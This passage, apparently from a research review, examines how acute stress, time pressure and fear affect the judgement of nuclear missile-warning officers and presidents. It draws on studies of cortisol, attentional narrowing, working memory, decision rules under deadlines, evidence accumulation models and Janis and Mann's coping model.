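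Finding faults is probably the most useful skill a warning crew can have, because it can quickly show that an alert is false. A crew that finds no fault learns much less, since a hidden fault and a real attack could look alike for the few minutes available. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with false data. Someone who had learned to treat strange data as a fault might keep looking for one while the missiles were in the air.

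### Confidence without accuracy

Officers and leaders cannot rely on feeling sure. Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together rather than on how good it is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence tends to make them too confident. The faulty chip behind the 1980 alarms inserted the number 2 at random, and the fault was noticeable because the displays disagreed. A training tape of a well-planned attack is equally false but much more convincing.

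Repeated false alarms can make people too confident that the next alarm is also false. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that after the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Dismissing an alarm has always turned out to be right, so each false alarm reinforces the habit. Simulator practice could also increase confidence. The participants in Hogarth's experiments were both confident and accurate, but people trained on an unrealistic scenario might feel just as confident.

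Software has a similar problem. Kahneman and Klein say a good algorithm needs a body of similar cases and a reliable way to check its answers. Thousands of recorded launches could meet those requirements for a program that identifies missiles. No such record exists for a program that estimates whether a nuclear war has begun, so a high confidence score from such a program would rest on its designers' assumptions.

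Some experts know where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist giving opinions outside their field. A warning officer who did the same might report high confidence that missiles were in flight and much lower confidence that they were a nuclear attack. US crews instead tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. That statement combines a judgement they have practised, whether missiles are in flight, with one that nobody has practised, whether those missiles are a nuclear attack.

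## What does acute stress do to attention and memory?

Warning officers learn their skills mostly on ordinary shifts, but in a real alert they would have to use them while frightened. Acute stress changes what people notice and how much they can keep in mind. These effects seem to depend on how long ago the stress began, which matters when people have only minutes to decide.

### Two waves of hormones

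The body responds to a threat in two waves. Within seconds it releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, which speed up the heart and make a person more alert. A slower chain of signals then makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, which enters the brain and acts on regions that people need for planning, remembering and reacting to emotional events (Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues, 2022, *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*). Cortisol peaks roughly 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins, according to *Stress and decision making* (Pabst, Brand and Wolf, 2013).

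If the stress begins with the warning, the president's few minutes to decide will end before cortisol peaks, and officers will have made their first assessment even sooner. Most experimenters who measure cortisol test people near the peak, when they expect the strongest effects. Their results therefore apply better to a warning that arrives late in a crisis, when a leader may have been under stress for hours, than to one that comes without notice.

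Pabst and colleagues compared the two phases using the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people prepare a speech for a job interview, deliver it to two stony-faced strangers in white coats and then do mental arithmetic aloud. The participants, forty men, played a dice game for pretend money. A bet on a single number could win or lose €1,000, while a much safer bet on four numbers could win or lose €100. Ten men played five minutes after the stress began, when they had prepared the speech but not yet given it. Ten more played at 18 minutes and another ten at 28. A control group of ten rested with magazines instead of taking the stress test.

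The men who played at 5 or 18 minutes bet more sensibly than the control group. Those who played at 28 minutes, near the cortisol peak, bet less sensibly than the other stressed men and took slightly more risks than the control group. With ten men in each group, this is only weak evidence that stress helps at first and does harm later.

Experiments with drugs can separate the two waves. In *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking*, volunteers took either cortisol, or a drug that stimulates the noradrenaline system, or both, or a placebo, then answered questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Cortisol led people to give more of the obvious wrong answers, while stimulating the noradrenaline system made no difference. This fits the dice results, since a person five minutes into an alert would have plenty of noradrenaline but little extra cortisol.

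Other evidence fits this pattern less well. Morava, Tari and colleagues (2023), in *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, gave 40 young adults the same stress test and measured how much switching between two eye-movement tasks slowed them down. The slowing disappeared straight after the stress and came back later. The improvement came about 20 minutes after the stress test began, around when cortisol usually peaks. The experiment had no unstressed group for comparison, although practice alone would not explain why the slowing returned.

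### Where attention goes

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of cues a person uses, an effect psychologists call attentional narrowing or tunnel vision. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, he thought this could help or harm performance. A frightened person may do better at a task that needs only a few cues, because they ignore irrelevant ones, but they start missing useful cues when the task needs many.

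Eyewitnesses to crimes provide the best-known example. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes how a weapon and the hand holding it may stand out to a frightened witness while other details fade. A witness may therefore remember the gun well but the robber's face poorly.

In 1971 Weltman, Smith and Egstrom tested whether simulated danger narrows attention. They put volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe it was simulating a 60-foot dive, although the pressure never changed. The volunteers became anxious and missed more lights at the edge of their view than people outside the chamber, but did just as well on the task in front of them. Weltman and Egstrom had earlier found that some novice divers responded more slowly to such lights in the open sea.

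The main task was in the centre of the chamber volunteers' view, so they could have been favouring either the centre or the task. *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) describes an experiment that moved the main task to the edge. High-school students did the task either alone or in front of an audience judging them. Their performance partly held up under stress, which suggests that people narrow their attention to their main task, wherever it appears.

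*Conditions under which Arousal Does and Does Not Elevate Height Estimates* describes another theory, arousal-biased competition, which holds that arousal strengthens attention to the most conspicuous cue and weakens attention to the rest. Threat may matter too. *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?* (Sørensen and Barratt, 2014) points out that most psychologists read Easterbrook as writing about arousal, although he attributed the narrowing of attention to a drive to withdraw. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a robbery, where the gun is conspicuous, threatening and important, but they make different predictions for a warning display.

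| If attention narrows to | The officer keeps noticing | The officer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The centre of view | Whatever is in the middle of the screen | Sensor status shown at the edge |
| The main task | Whatever the officer is trying to establish | Information that seems secondary |
| The most conspicuous cue | A flashing alarm or a loud voice | Readings that have not changed |
| The threat | Signs of an attack | Signs of a fault |

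Designers can deal with the first possibility by moving the radar status to the middle of the screen. The second depends partly on how officers understand their job, since an officer who is looking for faults might keep looking for them under stress. The last two are harder to counter, because the best evidence against a satellite alarm may be that the radars have detected nothing, and an empty radar display is neither conspicuous nor frightening.

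Stress may also spread attention too thinly rather than narrow it. *How does stress affect decision making?* (Open Forum, 2026), written by the researchers themselves, describes an experiment in which 42 people judged whether any combination of items would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Eye-tracking suggested that when people were both stressed and short of time, they looked at more of the items but spent less time on each. Keinan's earlier work on disorderly scanning under stress is consistent with this finding. An officer in this state might look at every part of the display but take in very little of it.

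Stress alone had little or no effect on the quality of these decisions, but stress and time pressure together reduced it by five percentage points. On problems that had a solution, the share of correct answers fell from 83% to 57%, because people became more likely to say that no combination would work. The researchers had not planned to study stress and time pressure together, but noticed afterwards that participants had run out of time on about a third of the decisions. They are now trying to replicate the result. If it holds up, experiments that study stress without a deadline will underestimate how much decisions would suffer in a missile alert, where officers and leaders would probably face both.

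### How much people can keep in mind

Working memory is the ability to keep a small amount of information in mind and update it while doing something. A warning officer might use it to combine a satellite report, the time since launch and a colleague's remark about a faulty data link. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch from one rule or line of thought to another. The officer would need it to abandon a first explanation that no longer fits the evidence.

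*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies of 2,486 people to see how acute stress affects these abilities and inhibition, which includes ignoring distractions and holding back automatic responses. It reports effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The last column of the table shows how many of 100 unstressed people an average stressed person would outperform if scores followed a bell curve. With no effect, the number would be 50.

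| Ability | Effect of acute stress | Unstressed people outperformed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 | 42 |
| Working memory, heavy load | −0.30 | 38 |
| Working memory, lighter load | −0.05 | 48 |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | 38 |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | 42 |
| Holding back an automatic response | +0.30 | 62 |

These losses are modest, and many stressed people would still do better than the average calm person. Working memory declined mainly when people had a lot to keep in mind. Shields and colleagues estimate a larger loss of 0.52 for heavy loads in the most carefully controlled studies. The result for flexibility comes from only six studies.

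Stress also impaired working memory more when it was more severe and when more time had passed since it began. This suggests that a nuclear alert would impair working memory more than a mock job interview does, but that the impairment would be smaller in the first few minutes. Nobody knows how these two effects would combine.

Cortisol does not seem to explain why stress impairs working memory. When researchers gave people cortisol as a drug, working memory got worse at first and then improved after about an hour, whereas after real stress it kept getting worse. The impairment was also no larger in studies where stress raised cortisol more. Shields and colleagues suggest that signals from the immune system, which rise later than cortisol, may contribute. A display or training programme designed around cortisol alone would therefore be based on weak evidence.

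The findings on inhibition are in dispute. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argues that Shields and colleagues misclassified several tasks. For example, they classified repeating a list of digits as a test of ignoring distractions, although most psychologists use it to test memory. They classified one button-pressing task the same way, but Dang thinks it tests whether people can hold back a response. After Dang reclassified that task, the apparent improvement in holding back responses shrank to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

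In *Response*, Shields (2017) defends the original categories. He cites earlier work in which people's scores on the disputed button-pressing task correlated with their scores on attention tests but not with their scores on standard tests of holding back a response. He adds that stress affected that task much as it affected the other distraction tasks. This second argument is weaker, because stress can affect two different abilities to a similar degree. Shields accepts Dang's main conclusion that the effect of stress on inhibition is still unsettled. It would therefore be unwise to assume that frightened officers will be better at stopping themselves from confirming an attack too quickly.

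Dang's reanalysis also found that stress had almost no effect on people's ability to repeat digits in the order they heard them. Stress may mainly impair people's ability to rework or combine information in working memory. If so, an officer could repeat a colleague's report accurately but fail to connect it with what the satellite shows.

Single experiments can produce much more alarming results. Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, tested 40 people and found differences of up to 5.7 standard deviations, about 19 times the largest average effect in the table. Yet the stressed group's anxiety had risen by less than half a point on a scale from 20 to 80. Such a small increase is unlikely to have caused such a large loss.

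The type of stress also matters. *Writing about a stressful experience can impair visual working memory* notes that the threat of an electric shock has not affected working memory the way standard stress tests do. This makes it harder to apply results from those tests to a missile alert, which threatens people physically.

### Recall, age and confidence

Acute stress also affects long-term memory. According to Mikneviciute and colleagues, it usually helps young adults retain what they have just experienced but makes it harder for them to recall what they learned earlier. A crew might struggle to recall a rarely used procedure during an alarm, yet remember the alarm vividly for years. A president might also struggle to recall a briefing from months before.

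Most of these findings come from young people, while the two most recent US presidents both held office in their late seventies or later. Mikneviciute and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of people with an average age of at least 60 and could combine the results of 12. Stress did not measurably harm older people's executive functions, the mental abilities used to plan and control actions. Their working memory improved slightly, if at all (+0.16, with a plausible range from −0.01 to +0.33), and their memory for events got somewhat worse (−0.26). The evidence is thin, but it gives no reason to assume an older leader would lose more working memory under stress than a younger one.

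Stress may also make people worse at judging their own accuracy. In *Hot metacognition*, Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) found that after acute stress, people's confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* reports a similar effect from cortisol given as a drug. In a missile alert, the crews' first message to their commanders is a statement of confidence, so this kind of error could affect everyone who relies on that message.

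### Do stressed people stop deliberating?

Yu's *Stress potentiates decision biases* (2016) proposes that stress shifts people from deliberation to intuition. In the studies Yu reviewed, stressed people relied more on habit and gut feeling and were less likely to revise a first judgement. Yu suggests that emotional responses gain influence over the slower reasoning that depends on the front of the brain, and presents this as a model for others to test.

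The idea that stress pushes people towards habit has held up poorly in later studies. In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025), Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues put about half of 129 people through a stress test. All the participants then learned to press particular keys in response to pictures, practising each response about 100 times to win money or avoid losing it. Afterwards they had to press whichever key produced a requested colour, even if it was not the one they had practised for that picture. The stressed participants found their new habits no harder to override than the unstressed ones did. Zwosta and colleagues also cite a failed attempt to repeat the original finding, and several other studies in which only some people shifted towards habit, such as those with a weak working memory.

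Yu may still be right that people stick to their first judgement, since a person can override a habit and yet fail to question a conclusion. Habits formed in a laboratory in one afternoon also differ greatly from an officer's years of experience. If stress did make officers rely more on intuition, it would probably do the most harm to their judgement of whether a foreign government has decided to attack, which they have never been able to practise.

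Starcke and Brand (2012), in *Decision making under stress*, reviewed experiments from 1985 to 2011 and concluded that whether stress helps or harms decisions depends on the task. In a 2016 meta-analysis, they found that stress made people choose somewhat worse on tasks where seeking rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy, but had no clear effect otherwise. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* gives their two possible explanations. Stressed people may chase large, immediate rewards and neglect possible losses, or they may choose unsystematically without considering every option. The second seems more relevant to a missile alert, which offers no obvious reward.

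### When stress helps

Police officers sometimes do better with a stronger stress response. *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?* describes an experiment in which researchers stressed police officers, then had them quickly decide whether to shoot armed and unarmed men in a computer simulation. Officers whose cortisol rose more made fewer mistakes. The researchers concluded that cortisol can help when a task requires vigilance and attention to threat.

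Easterbrook's hypothesis would explain this, because the officers needed only one cue, whether the man was holding a gun. A warning officer needs several cues from different places. The improvement was also greatest with armed black men, whom stereotypes present as the most threatening. A mistake with an armed man means failing to shoot, so the clearest gain was in responding to real threats. The main danger in a false missile alert is the opposite mistake, treating something harmless as an attack.

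The effects of stress also depend on whether people believe they can cope. Psychologists say that people are in a challenge state when they find a situation demanding but feel able to handle it, and in a threat state when the demands seem greater than their resources. The heart and blood vessels work more efficiently in a challenge state, so researchers can tell the two apart by physical measurements as well as by asking people how they feel.

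*Decisions Under Distress* describes an experiment that used positive or negative feedback to produce the challenge and threat states. Participants then answered questions that people tend to answer by adjusting a number they already know. Someone estimating when George Washington became president, for example, might start from 1776 and move forward a few years. People usually adjust too little. Participants in the challenge state adjusted more than those in the threat state, and differences in their cardiovascular responses helped explain why.

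A warning officer who starts from a machine's assessment faces a similar task, although nobody has tested whether the result applies to warning officers. Crews practise for alerts constantly, which should help them feel able to handle one. A president who has rarely rehearsed the decision seems more likely to feel threatened, and so to stay close to whatever the first adviser on the call said.

### Why the inverted-U curve predicts little

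Popular accounts often summarise all this with an upside-down U-shaped curve, in which performance improves as arousal rises to a moderate level, then worsens beyond it. The idea goes back to experiments Yerkes and Dodson published in 1908, in which mice learned to avoid electric shocks. *The Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine System in Stress and Arousal* notes that researchers have since heavily criticised the original study, although many still accept that moderate arousal is best.

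The curve is hard to prove wrong because it can explain both improvement and harm under stress, by placing the person below the peak in the first case and above it in the second. Predicting the effect of stress would require knowing where the peak lies for that person and task. The peak is supposed to come at a lower level of stress for difficult tasks, but *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* points out that nobody has a good objective definition of difficulty.

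Pabst and colleagues expected the men at 18 minutes to bet worse in the dice game if their noradrenaline had risen past the helpful level. The men bet better, and the researchers concluded that the increase had been moderate. Either result would have fitted the curve. The curve also represents arousal as a single quantity, although noradrenaline and cortisol rise at different times and may affect decisions in different ways.

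### The alarm without its context

A stressed officer watching a warning display is most likely to keep noticing the alarm, because it is conspicuous and threatening and the officer's main task is to judge it. The officer is more likely to lose track of the context, such as how tense relations are, whether an exercise is under way and whether the radars should have detected something by now. Much of this is not on the screen, so the officer has to hold it in working memory and combine it with the sensor reports. Stress seems to harm this kind of mental work most.

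An officer who lost track of the context would also lose track of the base rate, which is needed to judge whether a warning is more likely a false alarm or an attack. A president might depend even more on memory, because advisers would probably give much of the briefing orally. The president could remember the report of incoming missiles but forget that it came from only one kind of sensor.

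## How does a short deadline change the way people weigh evidence?

Even a calm officer can overlook the context of an alarm if there is too little time to consider it. Psychologists study time pressure largely apart from fear, by giving people a deadline for choosing between bets or judging everyday risks, though a deadline can itself make people anxious. In *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty* (2000), half the participants had a deadline and the rest could take as long as they liked. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reports that those with a deadline felt more anxious but also more energetic. A timed choice between bets is still much less frightening than a missile warning, so these experiments mainly show the effects of having too little time.

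### How people search in a hurry

The best-known account of how people adapt to a deadline is Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), a report for the US Navy that became a journal article in 1988. They wanted to see how people chose as well as what they chose. Sixteen students each saw a table of four bets. The top row gave the probabilities of four outcomes, which were the same for every bet, and each row below gave one bet's payoffs for those outcomes, from one cent to $9.99.

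Boxes covered all the numbers, and each box opened only while the student's mouse pointer was inside it. The software could therefore record which numbers each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Each student made 40 choices, half with no time limit and half with a 15-second limit. Unhurried students in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds. In a second experiment, ten other students had 25 seconds.

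| Measure | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit (second group) | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time spent on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search pattern, from −1 to +1 | −0.22 | −0.28 | about 0 | about 0 |

The students worked faster in both experiments. They also opened fewer boxes and spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome, although the change in that share could have been chance when they had 25 seconds.

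The search pattern shows whether the students also switched to a simpler rule. Its score moves towards +1 when someone reads along a row to weigh one bet in full, and towards −1 when they read down a column to compare all the bets on one outcome. With 15 seconds, the students read down the columns a little more, but with 25 seconds their search pattern did not change. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their rule only if that is not enough.

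There is strong evidence that people speed up under a short deadline. The order of the three responses is less certain, because it comes from comparing two small groups, and the change of rule in the 15-second group was small and narrowly missed statistical significance.

With practice, students chose about as accurately under a 15-second deadline as without one. Payne and colleagues scored accuracy from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for always picking the bet with the highest average payoff. In the first half of the session, students scored 0.33 with the deadline and 0.63 without it. In the second half, they scored 0.63 and 0.61. Warning crews may be more like the practiced students, and a president more like the students in the first half.

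### Why a thorough method can fail

Payne and colleagues also used a computer simulation to test which decision rules work best under a deadline. They broke each of ten rules into elementary steps, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers or multiplying them, and counted the steps to measure effort. They ran each rule on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. Under the most severe time pressure, the rule had to stop after 50 steps.

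The table gives the results for four of the rules. A score of 1 means choosing as well as the thorough rule does with unlimited time, and 0 means choosing at random.

| Rule | Steps needed without a limit | Considerations of similar importance: no limit → 50 steps | Considerations of very unequal importance: no limit → 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh every consideration for every option | 160 | 1.00 → 0.28 | 1.00 → 0.28 |
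| Count every consideration equally | 85 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| Use only the most important consideration | 60 | 0.69 → 0.47 | 0.90 → 0.59 |
| Eliminate options that fail on the most important consideration, then on the next | about 87 | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.65 |

The thorough rule did worst under the severe limit because it finished scoring one option before it started on the next. When time ran out, it chose the best option scored so far and might not have reached the others. Rules that looked briefly at every option did better. An officer short of time might therefore do better to check the best evidence for an attack and the best evidence for a fault than to examine one explanation in depth.

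No simple rule worked well in every situation. Weighing all considerations equally did well when they were of similar importance, but its score without a time limit fell from 0.89 to 0.41 once the researchers removed options that were worse than another in every respect. The scoring also favours the thorough rule. Payne and colleagues measured accuracy against that rule's choices, so no other rule could beat it without a time limit. The thorough rule also used the exact importance of each consideration, which nobody knows for signs of a nuclear attack.

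People don't always adapt well to time pressure. In Payne and colleagues' *When time is money*, participants' expected payoff fell the longer they took to decide. Those told to aim for accuracy ended up with a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort.

### Four cues, attack or fault

Suppose an officer has four pieces of evidence about an alarm. A satellite reports missiles, which counts for an attack with a weight of 0.4. The radars have not confirmed it, which counts against with a weight of 0.3. The number of missiles is oddly small and the political situation is calm, and each of these counts against with a weight of 0.15. The weighted sum is

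0.4 − 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.15 = −0.2.

A negative sum means a fault. The sum is a standard for judging shortcuts, since experienced officers seem to rely more on recognising situations than on adding up cues.

| What the officer uses | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All four cues, weighted | −0.2 | Fault |
| Strongest cue only | +0.4 | Attack |
| Two strongest cues | +0.1 | Attack |
| Three cues, leaving out political calm | −0.05 | Fault |
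| Three cues, leaving out the radars | +0.1 | Attack |
| All four cues, counted equally | one for, three against | Fault |

An officer who works faster but still considers all four cues reaches the same conclusion as an unhurried one. If the officer instead considers the cues one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the answer doesn't change until the third. Giving the cues equal weight also produces the right answer here and takes less effort than weighting them individually.

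Relying on the strongest cue alone is safe only if it outweighs all the others combined. With weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for instance, an officer could ignore the three smaller cues because they could never overturn the largest. In the satellite alarm example, the alarm weighs 0.4 and the other cues together weigh 0.6, so they could overturn it.

Forgetting the radars would change the officer's conclusion from "fault" to "attack", but forgetting either of the weaker cues would not. A short deadline can have the same effect even if the officer remembers every cue, because radars cannot detect a long-range missile until about ten minutes after launch. Before then, an empty radar screen is not evidence against an attack and should have a weight of zero. The remaining cues add up to +0.1, so the officer would conclude "attack" at five minutes and "fault" at twelve, even with the other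 weights unchanged.

The weights are illustrative. Political calm may deserve a much larger weight, because the same alarm can have a 1% or a 91% chance of being real, depending on the base rate.

### Does bad news count for more?

Time pressure may also change how much weight people give different kinds of evidence. According to Maule and Summers, Peter Wright found in 1974 that people short of time focused on negative information and neglected positive information.

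In *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) asked 36 people to choose between pairs of bets with the same average payoff, giving them 8, 16 or 32 seconds. With 8 seconds, people chose safer bets and spent more time looking at how much they could lose and how likely they were to lose it, while with 32 seconds they preferred to look at the possible winnings.

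A missile report is extremely negative information. If a deadline raised the weight of the satellite alarm in the example from 0.4 to more than 0.6, and the other weights stayed the same, the officer would conclude that the attack was real even after considering every cue.

However, some later experiments found that hurried people favoured positive information instead. Maule and Summers think that people concentrate on whatever matters most to the task, which was negative information in some experiments and positive in others. On that view, an officer who believed that missing an attack was the worst error would concentrate on the alarm, while one who most feared confirming a false alarm would concentrate on signs of a fault. The second officer's approach is probably safer when almost every alarm is false, but it could delay the response to a real attack.

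### Stopping too soon

The evidence may fluctuate during an alert, as when a track fades and returns, and the officer has to decide when to stop watching. Psychologists describe such decisions with evidence accumulation models, also called sequential sampling models.

Imagine a running total that starts at zero, halfway between a bound at +*a*, which means "attack", and a bound at −*a*, which means "fault". Evidence moves the total towards the correct bound at an average rate *v*, called the drift, while random noise of size *s* pushes it back and forth. The person decides when the total reaches either bound. The probability that it reaches the correct one is

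1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)).

Someone in a hurry can set the bounds closer together and decide on less evidence. The table shows how much accuracy this loses when *v* is 0.5 and *s* is 1. The average decision time, in arbitrary units, is (*a*/*v*) × (2 × accuracy − 1).

| Bound *a* | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.7 |

Moving the bounds closer by reducing *a* from 2 to 1 saves about 70% of the time but lowers accuracy from 88% to 73%. If clearer evidence then doubles *v* to 1, accuracy returns to 88% and the decision takes even less time.

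A prior leaning also matters more when people hurry. Suppose the alarm is false, but the officer starts half a unit towards "attack" because of an international crisis. The officer is right 79% of the time with *a* at 2, but only 46% of the time with *a* at 1, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Leaning towards "attack" may be reasonable in a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but a hurried officer collects too little evidence to correct the leaning if it is wrong.

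The most popular choice in an experiment can change as the deadline gets shorter. Researchers have explained this by assuming that people start out leaning toward one option. *Stochastic representation decision theory* offers a rival model that predicts such reversals without that assumption, so the explanation is still open.

Dror, Busemeyer and Basola (1999), in *Decision making under time pressure*, tested an evidence-accumulation model with a card game based on blackjack. As the model predicted, time pressure made players more cautious when the risk was low and bolder when it was high. Unhurried players usually gamble at low risk and refuse at high risk, and deciding on less evidence makes both choices less consistent. If the same holds in an alert, hurried crews would confirm more false alarms and dismiss more real attacks.

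The formula probably understates the value of waiting in a missile alert, because it assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate. Radar evidence arrives all at once, when the missiles should come into view, so an officer who decides just before then gives up far more evidence than the formula predicts.

### Do hurried people take more risks?

Forty years of experiments have not produced a consistent answer. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers covering 65,574 people. According to the paper's abstract, time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the results and reduced it in 61.5%. A summary for general readers reverses the two figures, but in either version more than a third of the results differ from the majority.

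*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports some of the largest experiments. About 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria chose between a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of a larger one. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds. The hurried group gambled less than the group that waited when they could win money (61% of choices compared with 67%) and more when they could lose it (53% compared with 46%).

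In one of the four experiments, a third group could answer whenever they liked. When facing losses, this group and the hurried group both gambled on 45% of choices, while people who had to wait gambled on 40%. The deadline apparently hadn't changed how often people gambled on losses, and the enforced wait had made them more cautious.

Other researchers got different results. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher and two colleagues compared a four-second limit with no limit, using 176 people in one experiment and 95 in another. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), Gong, Wang and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 26 students who had one second to choose. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reviews earlier work.

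| Source | Hurried people facing gains | Hurried people facing losses |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchler and colleagues | Less risk | More risk, but only compared with an enforced wait |
| *Tempus Fugit* | No effect | Less risk |
| Gong and colleagues | Less risk | More risk |
| *The BCD of response time analysis* | More risk in most studies | Less risk in two studies, including *Tempus Fugit* |

Gong and colleagues described the same outcome as either a gain or a loss. With 60 yuan at stake, for example, the certain option might be "keep 15" or "lose 45". A one-second limit made people more sensitive to this wording, but an earlier experiment that Maule and Summers cite found that time pressure made people less sensitive to wording. It would still be sensible to settle the wording of a president's briefing in advance, since a president with two minutes has little chance to reword the options.

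Studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Belli and colleagues found that experiments comparing a deadline with no deadline showed more risk-taking than those comparing a tight deadline with a looser one. People who had learned the odds from a description, as a president would have to, also took less risk than people who had learned them by experience.

Missed deadlines can also distort the results. *Risk time pressure and selection effects* warns that researchers often analyse only the people who answered in time, who may differ from the rest. In Kirchler's experiments, at most about 6% of hurried answers were missing, but some experiments on cooperation had excluded about half their participants. In an alert, a leader who misses the deadline has in effect decided not to launch under attack, so participants who answer too late may be as important to study as those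 who answer in time.

Even consistent results would not predict whether a president under time pressure would launch. The experiments usually offer a safe option and a risky one, but a president has no safe option, because launching and waiting could both end in disaster.

The option the president sees as the default may matter more. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that short decision times strengthened the effect of defaults that favour action. Their evidence included four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Formally, the default is to do nothing, because nothing launches unless the president orders it. But if Blair is right that crews work through their checklists expecting the president to authorise a response, a president on the call might come to see launching as the default.

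## Does hurried, incomplete search make decisions worse?

People with a short deadline look at less of the evidence, which may do little harm if they skip the least important parts. In their 1977 book *Decision Making*, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann doubted that frightened people are this selective. They argued that people who face a severe threat and expect to run out of time search frantically, then hastily choose whatever seems to offer an escape.

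When Janis and Mann were writing, most theories described a calm decision-maker who weighs the effort of thinking harder against the benefit. Janis and Mann held that making an important decision is itself stressful, because the person is drawn towards a course of action and away from it at the same time. The stress grows with the number and importance of the goals the person expects to sacrifice, and with the strength of their commitment to their present course.

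This account is based on research into how people respond to warnings of floods, tornadoes, air raids and severe illness, according to *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986). A missile warning resembles those cases, but people who hear a tornado warning only have to protect themselves, while a president would also have to decide whether to kill a great many other people.

### Four questions and five ways of coping

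In Janis and Mann's model, a threatened person considers four questions in order, and the first "no" determines how they cope. The examples in the table describe a family that has just heard a flood warning.

| Question | Way of coping if the answer is no | What the family might do |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if we carry on as before? | Unconflicted adherence: carry on | Stay at home and make dinner |
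| Are the risks serious if we change? | Unconflicted change: take an obvious alternative without examining it | Drive to a relative's house by the usual road |
| Is there hope of finding a better solution? | Defensive avoidance: escape the painful choice | Decide that the river has never come this far |
| Is there enough time to search and deliberate? | Hypervigilance: search in near-panic | Pack, unpack, then follow the first car that passes |

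If all four answers are yes, the person carries out a vigilant search, a thorough and orderly look at the options before choosing. ("Vigilant" here does not mean staying alert on a long watch.) Janis and Mann set seven standards for this search: the person should consider many options, take account of all their goals, weigh the costs and benefits, look for new information, accept it even when it is unwelcome, re-examine every option before choosing, and plan how to carry out the choice. They proposed rating each standard from zero to ten, since few real decisions would meet all seven in full.

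Janis later described a hypervigilant person as someone who switches rapidly between options and "seizes on a hastily contrived solution that seems to promise immediate relief". A guest in a burning hotel might try one staircase, run back to another, and then jump from a window although the first staircase was clear. This state arises when a person sees signs of danger they cannot ignore and expects time to run out. Someone who wrongly believes only seconds remain could therefore panic with ten minutes left, while a well-drilled crew might find five minutes enough.

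Defensive avoidance begins when every option looks terrible and a person loses hope. They can reduce their distress by no longer facing the choice squarely, and Janis and Mann describe three ways of doing this. One is to put the decision off, like a man with chest pains who decides to see how he feels after the weekend. Another is to pass it to someone else, as when a patient facing two dangerous operations tells the surgeon to pick. The third is bolstering, or exaggerating the merits of one option. A buyer who must decide on a house by evening might start to admire the garden and stop thinking about the damp.

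The political scientist Alexander George applied these ideas to nuclear crises in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (1986). He explains that when a strict deadline rules out delay, a leader is more likely to bolster, which means talking up one option and talking down its rivals. The leader may then choose sooner than necessary and lose the chance to learn more. Advisers who are eager to please, or as frightened as the leader, can make this worse.

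Avoidance doesn't necessarily ruin a decision if the person has time to recover. When China entered the Korean War, Harry Truman first blamed his Republican opponents before dealing with the crisis. George warns that a leader may not have time to recover in a sudden crisis.

### What fear does without a deadline

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether threat alone disrupts search. He asked 101 students to solve multiple-choice analogies on a computer, such as "glove is to hand as sock is to what?", with no time limit. One group faced a threat of electric shock they could control, a second faced one they could not, and the rest faced no threat.

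The threatened students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and their search was less orderly. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. They could have taken as long as they liked, so fear, not a deadline, cut their search short. A president who felt threatened might therefore stop looking at evidence before time ran out.

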